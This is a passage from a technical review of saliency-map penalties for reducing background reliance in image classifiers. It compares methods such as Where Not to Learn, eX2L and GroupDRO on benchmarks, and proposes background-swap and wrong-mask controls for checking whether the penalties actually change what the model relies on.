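*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the two uses of a mask. To compute the penalty, the method divides each photograph into 50 regions and searches for a small set that keeps the prediction when shown alone and weakens it when hidden. If the most important region is outside the object's mask, training reduces that region's effect on the prediction. Training also penalises any extra support from later regions outside the mask. This is closer to a test of reliance than a gradient is, because it measures how the output changes when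 parts of the image are hidden.

Two other groups of networks were trained with the same masks but without the map penalty. One was trained on photographs, some with the background blanked out, and the other on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, as in the Mixed-Rand test pictures. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

| Dataset and network | No masks | Blank backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Map penalty |
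|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6% | 64.4% | 64.8% | 65.4% |
| Saliency-Bench, vision transformer | 53.8% | 57.5% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-S, vision transformer | 79.1% | 76.9% | 74.9% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 73.1% |

The map penalty has the best average, 68.6% compared with 67.6% and 67.4%, but it scores highest in only three of the six rows. Its advantage comes from two ImageNet-S networks, where new backgrounds helped little or did harm. For ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench, three older map penalties also reached between 55% and 56%. Six different uses of the masks therefore brought almost the same gain, so the position of the map probably doesn't explain it.

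These tests used familiar kinds of photographs, so they do not show which approach works better at a new site. They also include another case where the maps improved but the predictions got worse. On ImageNet-S, two older penalties, XIL and MEGL, raised the vision transformer's pointing-game hit rate from 87% to 91% but lowered its accuracy from 79.1% to about 70%.

Some methods change the data and the maps together, which makes their results harder to interpret. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* trains one network to predict the label and another to predict the background, and penalises similarity between their Grad-CAM maps. It needs background labels but no masks. Its best version reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 23.7% for ERM.

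Most of that gap probably comes from how the training batches were sampled rather than from the map penalty. The *eX2L* networks trained on batches with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background, which removes the link between the two, while ERM trained on random batches. In a preliminary test of eleven similarity measures, *eX2L* had a worst-group validation accuracy of 80% to 86% with balanced batches and 16% to 53% with random ones. GroupDRO, which also used balanced batches but has no map penalty, reached 86.0%, better than three of the five *eX2L* versions in the final comparison.

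The map penalty may matter more on the hard version of Spawrious, where each dog breed appears with several backgrounds that change at test time. The best *eX2L* version scored 66.3% there, compared with 54.4% for GroupDRO. But the best version's score varied by about 9 points between runs, and other versions scored as low as 38.0%. An ERM network with balanced batches would be the right comparison for both datasets.

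### Meeting the penalty without changing reliance

A network can satisfy a map penalty in several ways without relying any less on the background. One is to move the evidence to other classes. As in the earlier softmax example, subtracting the bush's contribution to the coyote score from every class's score makes the coyote map dark on the bush but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the prediction still depends on the bush as much as before.

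A penalty on the difference between two class maps, as in ContrastiveCAM, would detect this. Setpal and Liu base their training method, context-regularised cross-entropy, on the same division of the class score into object and background positions. But a last-layer cell over the coyote can carry evidence from the bush, so the map could be entirely on the animal while the model still used the bush.

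GradMask penalises the input gradient, which is close to zero for a bush whose effect on the score has levelled off, so it cannot penalise the model for using that bush. The penalty in *eX2L* trains the network that predicts the background as well as the one that predicts the label. The two networks' maps can therefore separate because the background network's map has moved, while the label network still uses the water.

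A background swap after training would expose all of these cases. Researchers would put the same objects on several backgrounds absent from training and compare how much the probabilities change for the penalised model and for an ERM model trained on the same batches. If the penalised model's maps are cleaner but its probabilities change just as much, the penalty has changed the maps but not the model's reliance on the background. Checking the maps with a method that training did not use, as *Where Not to Learn* does, is also worthwhile, but it cannot replace the swap because two methods can agree on a map and both miss the bush.

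A penalty on saliency in the background can raise accuracy simply by regularizing the network, so experiments need a control for this effect. Researchers could repeat the training with each photograph's mask swapped for another photograph's, keeping mask size and penalty strength the same. If accuracy at new sites rises just as much with the wrong masks, keeping the maps off the background did not cause the improvement.
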